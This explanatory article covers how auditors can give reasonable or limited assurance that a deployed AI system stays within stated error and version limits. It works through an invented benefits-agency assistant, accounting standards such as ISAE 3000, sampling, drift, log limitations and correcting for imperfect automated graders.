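# Assurance levels for verifying that a deployed AI system stays within its operating thresholds

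## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to stay within its operating thresholds?

An operating threshold is a stated limit on a measured property of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in use, such as how often it gives wrong answers or fails to recognise a fingerprint. The limit covers a named population of uses over a named period. Unlike the test score a developer publishes at release, it concerns real use for as long as the system runs. The operator, the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its limits, usually also holds most of the evidence about whether the system has stayed within them. Regulators, customers and people affected by the system have to decide how much of that evidence to believe.

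In an invented example, a benefits agency runs an assistant that answers the public's questions about payments and eligibility. The assistant is built on a large language model (the kind of AI that generates text) and gives one million answers a month under three limits. The accuracy limit allows at most 1% of answers, or 10,000 a month, to be materially wrong, meaning wrong in a way that could change what a person claims or receives. The severe-harm limit allows at most 1 answer in 100,000, or ten a month, to contain dangerous advice, such as telling someone to stop taking a medicine in order to qualify for a payment. The approved-version rule requires the agency to run only the version and settings it has approved, at all times.

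### The model and the system

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear line between "AI model" and "AI system". In the practical distinction they propose, a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that uses them to turn an input into an output. A system is one or more models, plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the pieces. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the database the assistant searches and the temperature setting (how random the choice of words is) are therefore part of the system but not the model. Filters that block certain questions or answers also belong to the system, though some contain trained parameters of their own. Under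 the EU AI Act, too, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

The agency's limits apply to answers, which the whole system produces, so "AI system" has to mean the model together with its prompts, filters, tools, data sources and settings, in the configuration the public uses. Even if the vendor left the model unchanged for a year, the agency could make the answers inaccurate by loading last year's payment rates into the database.

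The difference between a model and the system built around it has already mattered in court. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the model's developers because components outside the model had led the model to produce it. The titles of companies' documents don't reliably show whether they cover a model or a system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering. If the agency approves only a model, its approval doesn't cover most of what its own staff can change.

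### Monitoring, evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

Monitoring is the loosest of these terms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any measurement after deployment, continuous or not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, defines the others in ways that also suit more modest cases. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party. Its purpose is to provide assurance, which is the confidence that other people can reasonably place in the conclusion.

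The agency is monitoring when it counts complaints every morning, and evaluating when it puts 500 test questions to the assistant before launch. Verification means working out whether the accuracy limit held in March, and the agency's own staff can do it. An operator can do a lot of monitoring without verifying anything, because a dashboard of response times doesn't show whether 1% of the answers were wrong. If an independent practitioner gathers the evidence and reports a conclusion that outsiders can rely on, the work becomes an assurance engagement, which accountants offer at two levels, reasonable and limited.

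Brundage and colleagues wrote for companies that develop the most capable models and leave aside firms that only deploy someone else's. They add that an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if the underlying model or system had also been audited. This is awkward for the agency, because part of the confidence it can offer the public then depends on a vendor it does not control.

### What a checkable limit has to name

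A claim can be hard to check even when it is stated as a number. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Four major Texas hospitals gave the company their patients' data. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, who thought the advertised figures were likely inaccurate, announced a settlement with Pieces. The law firm WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that for five years, whenever Pieces advertises such a figure, it must disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error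 rate.

The two accounts of the claim differ slightly. WilmerHale gives "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000" as two statements of the severe rate, whereas Healthcare Dive reports "<.001%" as a separate "critical hallucination rate". The two figures are arithmetically equal, but neither shows how "severe" differs from "critical" or whether the 100,000 refers to notes, sentences or patients.

Checking a limit requires knowing its metric, the population of uses it covers, the period, the tolerance and the required confidence. The limit on payment errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food aid program, specifies all five, though it doesn't involve AI. *Determination of State agency program performance* (eCFR), a federal regulation, states that a state owes money when there is a 95% statistical probability that its payment error rate has exceeded 105% of the national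 rate for at least the second consecutive year. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, so the limit that year was about 11.15%.

| Part of the limit | SNAP payment errors | The agency's accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Overpayments plus underpayments, as a share of the value of benefits | Share of answers that are materially wrong under the benefit rules in force that day |
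| Population of uses | Participating households in one state | Every answer to a member of the public, on every channel |
| Period | A fiscal year, at least two in a row | A calendar month |
| Tolerance | 105% of the national rate | 1% |
| Required confidence | 95% that the state went over | 95% that the agency did not go over |

The claim "Our assistant is highly accurate" then becomes "In each calendar month, at most 1% of all the answers the assistant gives the public are materially wrong under the benefit rules in force on the day of the answer, and the agency can show this with 95% confidence."

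Each part can go wrong independently. The metric needs a ground truth, which is the correct answer to compare an output with, and a grader, which is the person or model that decides whether the output counts as a failure. SNAP reviewers judge each case against the programme's written certification policy. If two of the agency's experts cannot agree on which errors are material, the agency does not yet have a metric.

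Measuring the error rate over a broad population can hide a high error rate in one part of it. Suppose 50,000 of the month's million answers concern disability payments and 10% of those are wrong, while 0.4% of the other 950,000 are wrong. That makes 5,000 plus 3,800 wrong answers, or 0.88% of the total. The agency is within its overall limit even though one in ten disability answers is wrong, so it should set a separate limit for disability questions.

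Confidence matters because the agency won't grade a million answers a month and has to estimate the error rate from a sample. Requiring 95% confidence means using a method that would pass a system whose error rate is over the limit at most five times in a hundred. As the last row of the table shows, the burden of proof can fall on either side. SNAP gives the state the benefit of the doubt by requiring the federal government to show that the state went over. If an agency's sample points to an error rate of 0.9%, give or take 0.3 points, it hasn't been shown whether the agency kept or broke its limit. For a promise made to the public, the stricter reading, which requires the agency to show that it kept its limit, seems right because the doubt then falls on whoever made the promise. This reading also demands more of the operator, who needs either a bigger sample or a system comfortably below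 its limit.

### Who sets the limits

Some thresholds come from law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) covers accuracy values and how to monitor them for the EU's Entry/Exit System, which registers non-EU travellers at the EU's borders. According to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for entry exit system*, a fingerprint search may miss at most 1.5% of the people it should find, or 1% if it also uses a facial image, and the limit for false matches is 0.1%. The EU agency eu-LISA measures performance at least monthly. A European benefits agency would probably have to get its thresholds from elsewhere for now. Even if its assistant counted as high-risk, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems meant for public authorities do not apply until August 2030, according to the timetable in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the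 European Union*.

Thresholds can also come from contracts, as when a buyer writes an error rate into the purchase. Sun and colleagues see no harm in the parties deciding for themselves where the model ends and the system begins, provided that some identifiable party bears each obligation. Organisations also set their own limits, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold AI companies to their own stated policies as well as to regulation and industry best practice. The invented agency's limits are self-imposed. An operator that expects a bad month can quietly loosen such a limit, so the evidence should include a dated copy of the wording.

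### Drift

A limit covers a period, and things change during it. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and right answers, or in the system itself. Researchers have reached little consensus on names for its varieties, as *Frouros* (2022), a paper on a software library for detecting drift, concedes. Its formal starting point is the joint probability of an input X and its right answer y:

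P(X, y) = P(y | X) × P(X)

A change in P(X) is a change in the inputs. For example, a factory closes, and the agency's assistant suddenly gets thousands of questions about redundancy, a topic that used to come up a few times a week. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls this covariate drift, and *Frouros* calls it data drift.

A change in P(y | X), which is concept drift in the strict sense, means that the same question now has a different right answer. For example, if Parliament raises the savings limit from 1 April, a claimant with £12,000 in savings who was ineligible on 31 March becomes eligible the next day. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial data streams, distinguishes abrupt drift like this from gradual drift, in which the old and new patterns coexist for a while, and from recurring drift, such as seasonal change. An abrupt change whose date is set in law is probably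 among the easiest to prepare for.

The formula has no term for the system, but a service built on someone else's model can change even when the questions and the rules stay the same. The model version may change because the vendor puts a newer model behind the same product name. Configuration drift is a change in prompts, filters, routing, tools or settings that makes the system differ from the one assessed. For example, someone on the web team might shorten the system prompt to get brisker replies and cut the line that sends medical questions to a human adviser.

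None of this necessarily breaks the accuracy limit, since the redundancy questions might be easy and the newer model might be better than the old one. But even if every answer improves, an unapproved change of model or settings breaks the approved-version rule as soon as it goes live.

### Why the three limits need different evidence

An auditor can check the accuracy limit by reading a random sample of answers and counting the wrong ones. If the agency's error rate is exactly 1%, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain about ten errors.

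The same 1,000 answers are nearly useless for checking the severe-harm limit. If the assistant were exactly at the agency's limit of ten dangerous answers in a million, the sample would have about a 1% chance of containing even one. If it gave out 100 pieces of dangerous advice a month, ten times what the agency allows, the sample would still contain none about nine times in ten. Evidence about failures this rare must also come from automated searches through all the records, user reports, and deliberate attempts to provoke the failure.

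The approved-version rule concerns which software and settings are running, rather than a rate. If traffic is even, an hour on unapproved settings affects about 1,400 answers. All of them may be correct, in which case no amount of grading would reveal the breach. An auditor needs evidence of which software and settings were running at each moment, and some reason to trust that evidence when the operator supplies it. This evidence cannot show that the answers were right, since the approved version will keep quoting the old savings limit after 1 April unless someone updates its data. But it does affect how widely an auditor can apply other evidence. Answers graded in the first week of March are weak evidence about the fourth week if a different system was answering by then.

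## What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?

Reasonable and limited assurance are the two levels at which an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, can report on someone else's claim. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does more work, accepts less risk of being wrong and gives an opinion on whether the claim is correct. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is wrong. The definitions come from International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for almost any subject other than past financial results. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) adopted a version with the same core text, *ISAE (UK) 3000 (July 2020)* (2020). The standard's examples include sustainability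 reports and compliance with a law, and an AI system's error rate can fit the same framework.

### The definitions

Every assurance engagement involves at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner gathers evidence about it, and the intended users rely on the report. In the invented example, these are the benefits agency, its auditor and the public.

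Suppose the agency publishes a statement that its assistant stayed within the accuracy limit in March, meaning that at most 1% of its answers were materially wrong. Engagement risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when that statement is materially misstated, for example by endorsing it when the rate was 1.4%. Rejecting a true statement would also be a mistake, but engagement risk doesn't include it.

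Paragraph 12 of the standard defines both levels by this risk. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces it to "an acceptably low level in the circumstances of the engagement". In a limited assurance engagement, the remaining risk is greater but still acceptable. The assurance must nevertheless be "meaningful", that is, likely to raise the users' confidence "to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential".

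The standard attaches no percentage to either level, so reasonable assurance does not mean 95% confidence. It describes the level of assurance as "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", and Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, uses the same words in its version. Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because practitioners test only a selection of items, internal controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

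The 95% in the agency's accuracy limit is part of the claim and sets how strong the agency's own sampling evidence has to be. The level of assurance instead describes how thoroughly the auditor checked that claim, so an auditor could give limited assurance even on a claim that includes a 95% confidence requirement.

### What the practitioner has to do

Where the two levels require different work, the standard sets out paired paragraphs marked L and R.

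| Step | Limited assurance (L) | Reasonable assurance (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the subject (46) | Identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely | Identify and assess the risks of material misstatement |
| Understanding how the operator produced its figures (47) | Consider the process | Evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls and establish, by more than asking staff, that they are in place |
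| Gathering evidence (48) | Direct procedures at the likely areas | Respond to the assessed risks, and test whether controls work if the practitioner relies on them or cannot get enough evidence without them |
| Reacting to surprises (49) | If a material misstatement seems possible, do more work until the matter is settled | If new evidence conflicts with the risk assessment, revise it and change the planned work |

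To give limited assurance that the system stayed within its accuracy limit, the auditor might interview the agency's graders, read their instructions, compare the reported error rate with the number of complaints, and regrade a few dozen answers. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also trace how the agency draws its sample, test whether the graders followed their instructions all month, and regrade many more answers.

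A practitioner giving limited assurance may also use coarser data, such as quarterly figures instead of monthly ones, but these can hide a breach of a monthly limit. Error rates of 0.7%, 0.7% and 1.3% in three equally busy months average 0.9%, so the agency appears to meet its limit for the quarter even though it broke the limit in the third month.

Even in a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner must follow up on a warning sign. In one of the standard's examples, the criteria permit a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%, which may be close enough to require more work. The agency's auditor would be in much the same position if 0.9% of the answers in a sample were wrong.

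A practitioner who has gathered too little evidence cannot give even a limited conclusion, even if nothing suspicious turned up. An operator also can't switch to limited assurance because it is unable to supply the evidence for reasonable assurance. If the agency has lost half of March's records, for example, it can't use that loss as a reason to request the cheaper limited assurance report.

### What stays the same at both levels

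Criteria are the benchmarks for measuring the subject. For the accuracy limit, they include the benefit rules in force on the day and the definition of a materially wrong answer. Both reasonable and limited assurance require criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results with them. "Highly accurate" is too vague to be a suitable criterion at either level.

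Materiality doesn't change with the level of assurance either, because it depends on what the report's readers need to know. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence their decisions about the assistant. The agency has to distinguish this from a materially wrong answer by the assistant, which matters to the person who asked. If the agency reports an error rate of 0.80% and the true rate is 0.83%, few readers would care. If it reports 0.98% and the true rate is 1.01%, the gap is the same size, but the agency has broken its limit. The standard lists deviation from a threshold as one of the factors that affect materiality.

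An auditor can provide either level of assurance through an attestation engagement or a direct engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor does the measuring. The agency would grade a sample of answers and report the error rate, and the auditor would check the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor grades the answers and reports the rate. The agency cannot turn this into an attestation engagement by endorsing the auditor's figure afterwards.

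A direct engagement removes the agency's graders as a source of error or bias, which helps when applying the definition of a wrong answer takes judgement. But the auditor then needs people who know benefit law and still depends on the agency's records of what the assistant told the public.

### The audit risk model

ISAE 3000 divides engagement risk into three components, and financial auditors often multiply them to plan their work:

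audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how likely a material misstatement would be if the operator had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the operator's controls fail to prevent it, or to catch and correct it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it. The auditor can directly influence only detection risk.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees audits of US listed companies, illustrates the arithmetic with a target audit risk of 5%. Suppose the agency's auditor sets inherent risk at 100%, the most cautious assumption, and judges that the agency's weekly quality checks would catch a false statement about half the time. Control risk is then 50%:

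5% = 100% × 50% × detection risk

detection risk = 5% ÷ 50% = 10%

In a hypothetical 100 months when the agency's statement would have been false without any checks, the agency's staff catch 50 false statements, the auditor catches 45 of the remaining 50, and five get through.

If the agency has weak monitoring, the auditor may have to set control risk at 100%. The allowable detection risk then falls to 5%, so the auditor has to catch 95 of 100 false statements instead of 45 of 50. In the simplest sampling plan for a 1% limit, this takes about 30% more graded answers. If strong controls reduce control risk to 10%, the auditor could tolerate a detection risk of 50%.

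The extra 30% probably understates the effect of weak monitoring. The auditor can't rely on the agency's weekly checks without evidence that they work. Weak monitoring also tends to leave gaps in the records, which a bigger sample can't fill. AS 2315 describes the same problem in accounting, where an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. If the agency never logged the answers its assistant gave by telephone, the auditor could grade every logged answer and still learn nothing about the telephone answers.

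The PCAOB cautions that the model isn't a complete mathematical formula. Its inputs are judgements, and multiplying them treats the risks as independent. That assumption could easily fail for an AI system. If the agency and the auditor use the same language model to grade answers, and it misapplies the rule on savings, both will pass the same wrong answers. The chance of both missing the problem is then higher than multiplying the risks would indicate.

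### How the conclusions read

With reasonable assurance, the auditor's conclusion on the accuracy limit could be:

> In our opinion, the agency's statement that at most 1% of the answers its assistant gave the public in March were materially wrong is, in all material respects, fairly stated.

With limited assurance, it could be:

> The agency states that at most 1% of the answers its assistant gave the public in March were materially wrong. Based on the work described in this report, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that this statement is not fairly stated, in all material respects.

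A limited assurance conclusion is harder to interpret than a reasonable assurance conclusion because it reports only that the auditor found no problems, and the significance of that depends on how hard the auditor looked. A limited assurance report must therefore summarise the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

Both examples are unmodified conclusions. The practitioner has to modify the conclusion if the statement is materially wrong or if important evidence is missing. The form of the modification depends on whether the problem is pervasive, which roughly means that it affects a large part of the information or something fundamental to it.

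| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's statement is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The practitioner can't get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the statement "except for" a described matter. If the agency reported error rates for 12 subjects and only the rate for housing payments was wrong, the auditor could qualify the conclusion for housing. An adverse conclusion means the auditor rejects the statement, which would probably happen if the overall error rate were 1.4%. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to reach a conclusion, perhaps because the agency deleted three weeks of records. The auditor can also withdraw where the law allows.

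The standard's model wording for an adverse conclusion is the same at both levels and omits the phrase "nothing has come to our attention". A limited assurance engagement can therefore produce a firm finding that an operator broke its limit, even though it can give only modest support to the claim that the operator stayed within it.

One report can contain separate conclusions at different levels. The agency's auditor might give reasonable assurance on the accuracy limit and only limited assurance on the severe-harm limit, which a random sample can barely test. According to the standard, though, the worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion are for users, the more assurance they need for it to be meaningful, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. Dangerous advice probably has the worst consequences of anything the agency limits, so the public may most need reasonable assurance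 on the severe-harm limit.

### Agreed-upon procedures

An accountant can also do work for an operator without giving any assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on specific checks, and the accountant reports the factual results. For example, the agency might ask the accountant to regrade 200 specified answers. If three were wrong, the accountant would report that, but would draw no conclusion about the million answers in March.

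The result may be useful, but the accountant isn't responsible for deciding whether 200 answers were enough or the right ones. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides what work to do and has to do more if the findings call for it. If an AI performance report carries an accounting firm's name but has neither a conclusion nor a stated level of assurance, it probably isn't an assurance report.

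### US examinations and reviews

In the United States, a reasonable assurance engagement is called an examination, and a limited assurance engagement is called a review. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) based its standards for both on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*. An older interpretation, the PCAOB's *AT Section 9101*, requires enough evidence to limit the risk to an "appropriately low" level in an examination and a "moderate" level in a review. The comparison gives no percentages.

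The term "attestation engagement" can mislead because its meaning varies between standards. In the international standard, it means an engagement where someone other than the practitioner does the measuring. In the AICPA's standards, it also covers agreed-upon procedures, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, so a US firm can truthfully say it performed an attestation engagement without having given any assurance.

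US standard-setters have also been warier of limited assurance on compliance. Under a PCAOB standard for fiscal years beginning before June 2014, practitioners were not to accept a review of an organisation's compliance with specified requirements. ISAE 3000, by contrast, includes model wording for a limited assurance conclusion about compliance with a law.

The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revisions in two drafts, dated 26 February and 25 March 2026. The comment period closed on 30 June with 23 responses, according to the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026). If the board adopts the changes, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029.

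AICPA staff describe the main changes in the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*. Practitioners would have to assess risks, including fraud, more rigorously in examinations. Reviews would still centre on inquiry and analytical procedures (comparisons that test whether figures are plausible), and inquiry alone would not be enough. A practitioner who couldn't get enough evidence in a review could give a qualified conclusion, or a disclaimer if withdrawing wasn't practicable.

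The draft for reviews would not require the practitioner to obtain evidence that the information is accurate and complete, though the practitioner would still have to consider whether it is relevant and reliable. This may be the most important difference between the two services for an AI operator. A reviewer could compare the agency's error rates from month to month, find them plausible and finish the review without testing whether the underlying log contained every answer.

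Both new subject-specific sections in the drafts concern sustainability reporting. In an engagement on an AI system's error rate, the practitioner would therefore have to use the general sections and work out how to apply them to prompts, graders and model versions.

Internationally, the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) adds an item for "other subject matter-specific assurance engagements". The plan gives the tagging of digital financial reports as an example and doesn't mention AI. The board plans to gather information in 2026 and has not decided what to do next. It also wants to know how closely such engagements relate to general-purpose external reporting, which affects whether they fall within its remit. A public statement about a chatbot's error rate might not be close enough to qualify.

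### Is limited assurance too broad to be useful?

Critics can object that "limited assurance" covers too wide a range to be informative, because the standard allows meaningful assurance to range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable. One auditor might interview the agency's staff and compare its error rates with complaint numbers. Another might also regrade 200 randomly chosen answers. If neither found a problem, both could write the same conclusion, although the second report would deserve much more confidence.

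The level of limited assurance is meant to vary, because what counts as meaningful assurance depends on the subject and on what the users need. Standard-setters therefore say that readers shouldn't rely on the report's conclusion alone. The FRC's text requires a summary of the work, normally more detailed than in a reasonable assurance report, and suggests naming some of the procedures that the practitioner left out. A practitioner may not use a symbol, such as a badge on a website, without making the written report readily available.

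The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets the standards for government audits, wants less variation among reviews. The GAO (2026) objected in its comments on the AICPA drafts that the proposed sustainability review requires more work than other reviews, which could lead users to believe that it gives more assurance. It argued that an examination is the right response when a review doesn't give enough assurance. It also doubted that users would notice the difference between two technical phrases meant to distinguish the reports, though it thought the rest of the report should make the type of engagement clear.

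The standard-setters' reply works for a regulator or large customer who reads the whole report and can judge the procedures. It is much weaker for a benefits claimant who sees "independently assured" above a chat window. The GAO's remedy would make the label more informative, but it would also discourage practitioners from doing extra work in a review, and an AI operator might gain more from having 200 answers regraded than from a more clearly defined category. An operator that publishes a limited assurance conclusion can answer most of the objection by stating beside it how many answers the practitioner graded, how the practitioner chose them and how many were wrong.

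## What can logs and routine metrics show, and what can they not?

A log is an automatic record of events in a system. A routine metric is a figure the operator regularly calculates from the log, such as the average response time. Logs and metrics can show that a system answered, how quickly, and whether a filter activated. They can't show whether the answer was right, because the log doesn't contain the correct answer to compare it with. The hypothetical benefits agency therefore can't check its 1% accuracy limit from its logs alone.

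### What a deployed system records

Current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. The operator of a public assistant would probably also count refusals, filter flags, user ratings and escalations to a human adviser.

| Record | What it establishes | What it only suggests | What it misses |
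|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | What the user asked and what the assistant replied | Which topics are growing, and which answers look odd | Whether the reply was correct |
| Version identifiers | Which label the software attached to the answer | Which model and settings produced it | Changes behind an unchanged label |
| Latency | How long the user waited | An overload, or a change of model or hardware | Everything about the content |
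| Errors | That a request failed technically | A fault in one component | Wrong answers that arrived without a technical fault |
| Refusals | That the assistant declined to answer | A change in the questions or in the assistant's caution | Bad answers to questions it should have declined |
| Filter flags | That some text matched a filter's rule | Harmful content | Harmful content that the filter can't recognise |
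| User ratings | That certain users clicked a button | Satisfaction | Silent users, and errors that users can't recognise |
| Escalations | That a conversation went to a human adviser | Hard questions or poor answers | People who believed a wrong answer and left |

Several of these metrics can improve when the service gets worse. If someone deletes the instruction that sends medical questions to a human adviser, escalations fall, and on a dashboard the assistant appears to need less help.

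Refusals can also distort the error rate. Suppose the assistant declines 200,000 of the month's million questions and gets 9,600 of the other 800,000 wrong. The error rate is 1.2% if refusals are excluded and 0.96% if they count as answers, and whether the agency has stayed within its limit depends on which rate it uses. The agency should specify in the limit whether refusals count, before it sees the figures.

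Ratings come from an unrepresentative minority. A participant in a workshop that Rao and colleagues describe expected users to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. In addition, benefit claimants ask because they don't know the rules, so they may well give the assistant a thumbs-up when it wrongly tells them they qualify.

Software logs also leave out much of what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and the system, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercises. The agency's log might show that a conversation reached an adviser at 10:14, but not whether the adviser read the assistant's earlier answer or corrected it.

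All of this assumes that the log is complete and that nobody has altered it, and an auditor needs separate evidence for both.

### A clean record of a wrong answer

Suppose the savings limit rises on 1 April and nobody updates the assistant's database. On 2 April a claimant with £12,000 in savings asks whether she qualifies, and the assistant wrongly tells her she doesn't. Every routine metric is normal. The log records the approved version, a reply in 1.8 seconds, no technical error and no filter flag, and the claimant thanks the assistant before closing the window.

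Someone has to compare the answer with the rule in force on 2 April to discover the error. This usually takes an expert's time. Sometimes the ground truth comes later from the agency's ordinary work, when it decides a claim and can compare its decision with what the assistant said. But this claimant may never apply, because the assistant told her not to bother. Checking answers only against decided claims would miss many of the people the assistant wrongly turned away.

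Workshop participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. An operator can measure latency for every answer with almost no effort, but a benefits expert might need ten minutes to check whether one answer is correct. The operator can easily end up with forty charts of latency and none of correctness.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

An automated grader can read a million answers a month, which is too many for the agency's experts. The grader is usually another language model that receives the question, the answer and the relevant rules, and either passes the answer or flags it as wrong. It passes some wrong answers and flags some correct ones, so the share of answers it flags is not the failure rate.

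Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches, and c the share of good answers that it passes. The share of answers it flags, f, is made up of real failures and false alarms:

f = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true failure rate gives:

p = (f + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 1.8% of March's answers, or 18,000. It catches 80% of real failures and passes 99% of good answers. Then:

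p = (0.018 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.008 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.0%

The unrounded figure is 1.01%, just over the agency's limit. The next table shows what happens if the grader passes slightly more or fewer good answers, while the number of flags and the 80% catch rate stay the same.

| Good answers that the grader passes | False alarms | Real failures caught | All real failures | True failure rate |
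|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 14,900 | 3,100 | 3,800 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 8,100 | 10,100 | 1.0% |
| 99.5% | 4,900 | 13,100 | 16,400 | 1.6% |

With the same 18,000 flags, the agency is either comfortably within its limit or far over it, depending on a difference of half a percentage point in the grader's error rate. A lower error rate means the assistant is performing worse, because if fewer of the flags are false alarms, more of them must be real failures.

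Half a percentage point matters this much because nearly all the answers are good. Half a percent of 990,000 good answers is about 5,000, which is half the errors the limit allows. The catch rate has a smaller effect. If the grader passes 99% of good answers but catches 70% of failures instead of 80%, the estimate rises only from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

A single accuracy figure for a grader is therefore of little use. The grader in the middle row is right about 98.8% of the time, but a grader that passed every answer without reading it would be right 99% of the time and would never find an error. An operator needs to measure the catch rate and the pass rate separately, and on its own kind of question, because a grader that does well on general knowledge could still misapply a rule about savings. Rao and colleagues give no accuracy rates for model graders. They list the balance between automated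 and human-validated monitoring as an open question, and they note that monitoring results often don't carry over from one use to another.

If the grader passes around 99% of good answers, experts have to check about 1,500 good answers to measure that rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, and about 6,000 to get within a quarter of a point. But they could measure the assistant's error rate about as precisely without the grader by grading 1,500 random answers themselves. The grader saves labour only if the agency can reuse the grader's measured error rates for several months, which becomes risky when the questions change or the vendor updates the grading model.

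A cheaper method is to have experts read a random sample of the flagged answers. If they read 300 and find that 45% are real failures, that implies 8,100 real failures among all 18,000 flags. Dividing by the 80% catch rate gives about 10,100 failures in all, or 1.0% of answers. Allowing for chance in the sample, the range is roughly 0.9% to 1.1%. This is much narrower than the range in the table because it uses the experts' direct count instead of an assumption about false alarms.

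The result still depends on the catch rate. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, the same 8,100 imply a failure rate of about 1.35%. The catch rate is hard to measure because the missed failures, about 2,000 in this example, are scattered among the 982,000 answers the grader passed. The agency could write wrong answers on purpose and see how many the grader flags, but invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

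The correction cannot work for the severe-harm limit of ten dangerous answers a month. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and ten real cases would barely change the total number of flags. The grader could still help staff find dangerous answers. If it catches 80% of them, staff who read every flagged answer would find about eight of the ten after reading about 10,000 answers instead of a million.

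### What practitioners told NIST

Missing ground truth is a common complaint among people who monitor AI systems. Rao and colleagues wrote the study NIST AI 800-4 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026. They reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with federal agencies, one with outside experts and a larger one with a consortium of organisations that NIST convenes. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements into themes.

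The study reports over 250 participants, although the attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. NIST didn't record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The study is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how many operators have each problem. Its literature review stops in June 2025, so it may miss newer methods.

The study divides monitoring into six categories:

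| Category | What operators measure |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and other rules |
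| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society |

The agency's accuracy limit falls under functionality, and its approved-version rule probably fits best under compliance. Latency and technical errors, which are the easiest things to log, are operational.

On functionality, participants asked whether operators had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Without a baseline, the agency can't tell whether 40 complaints a day is a lot. But baselines are more useful for detecting drift than for showing that a system meets an absolute limit. If the assistant was already getting 2% of answers wrong when the agency began counting complaints, 40 a day would look normal even though the agency was breaking its limit every month.

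The study quotes a paper by Dolin and colleagues, which describes correct labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants in the study also complained about a lack of good reference data.

They also described how hard it is to keep logs across distributed infrastructure, where different machines or companies each hold part of the record. The agency's web team might log the conversation, while its vendor logs the model calls and a third company logs the filter decisions. Unless all three attach the same identifier to a request, an auditor who finds a wrong answer may be unable to tell which model version produced it or why the filter let it through.

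Better logs can also conflict with privacy. The study cites a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. The agency's logs would include details of people's illnesses, debts and family circumstances, and an auditor would have to see the question to regrade an answer.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

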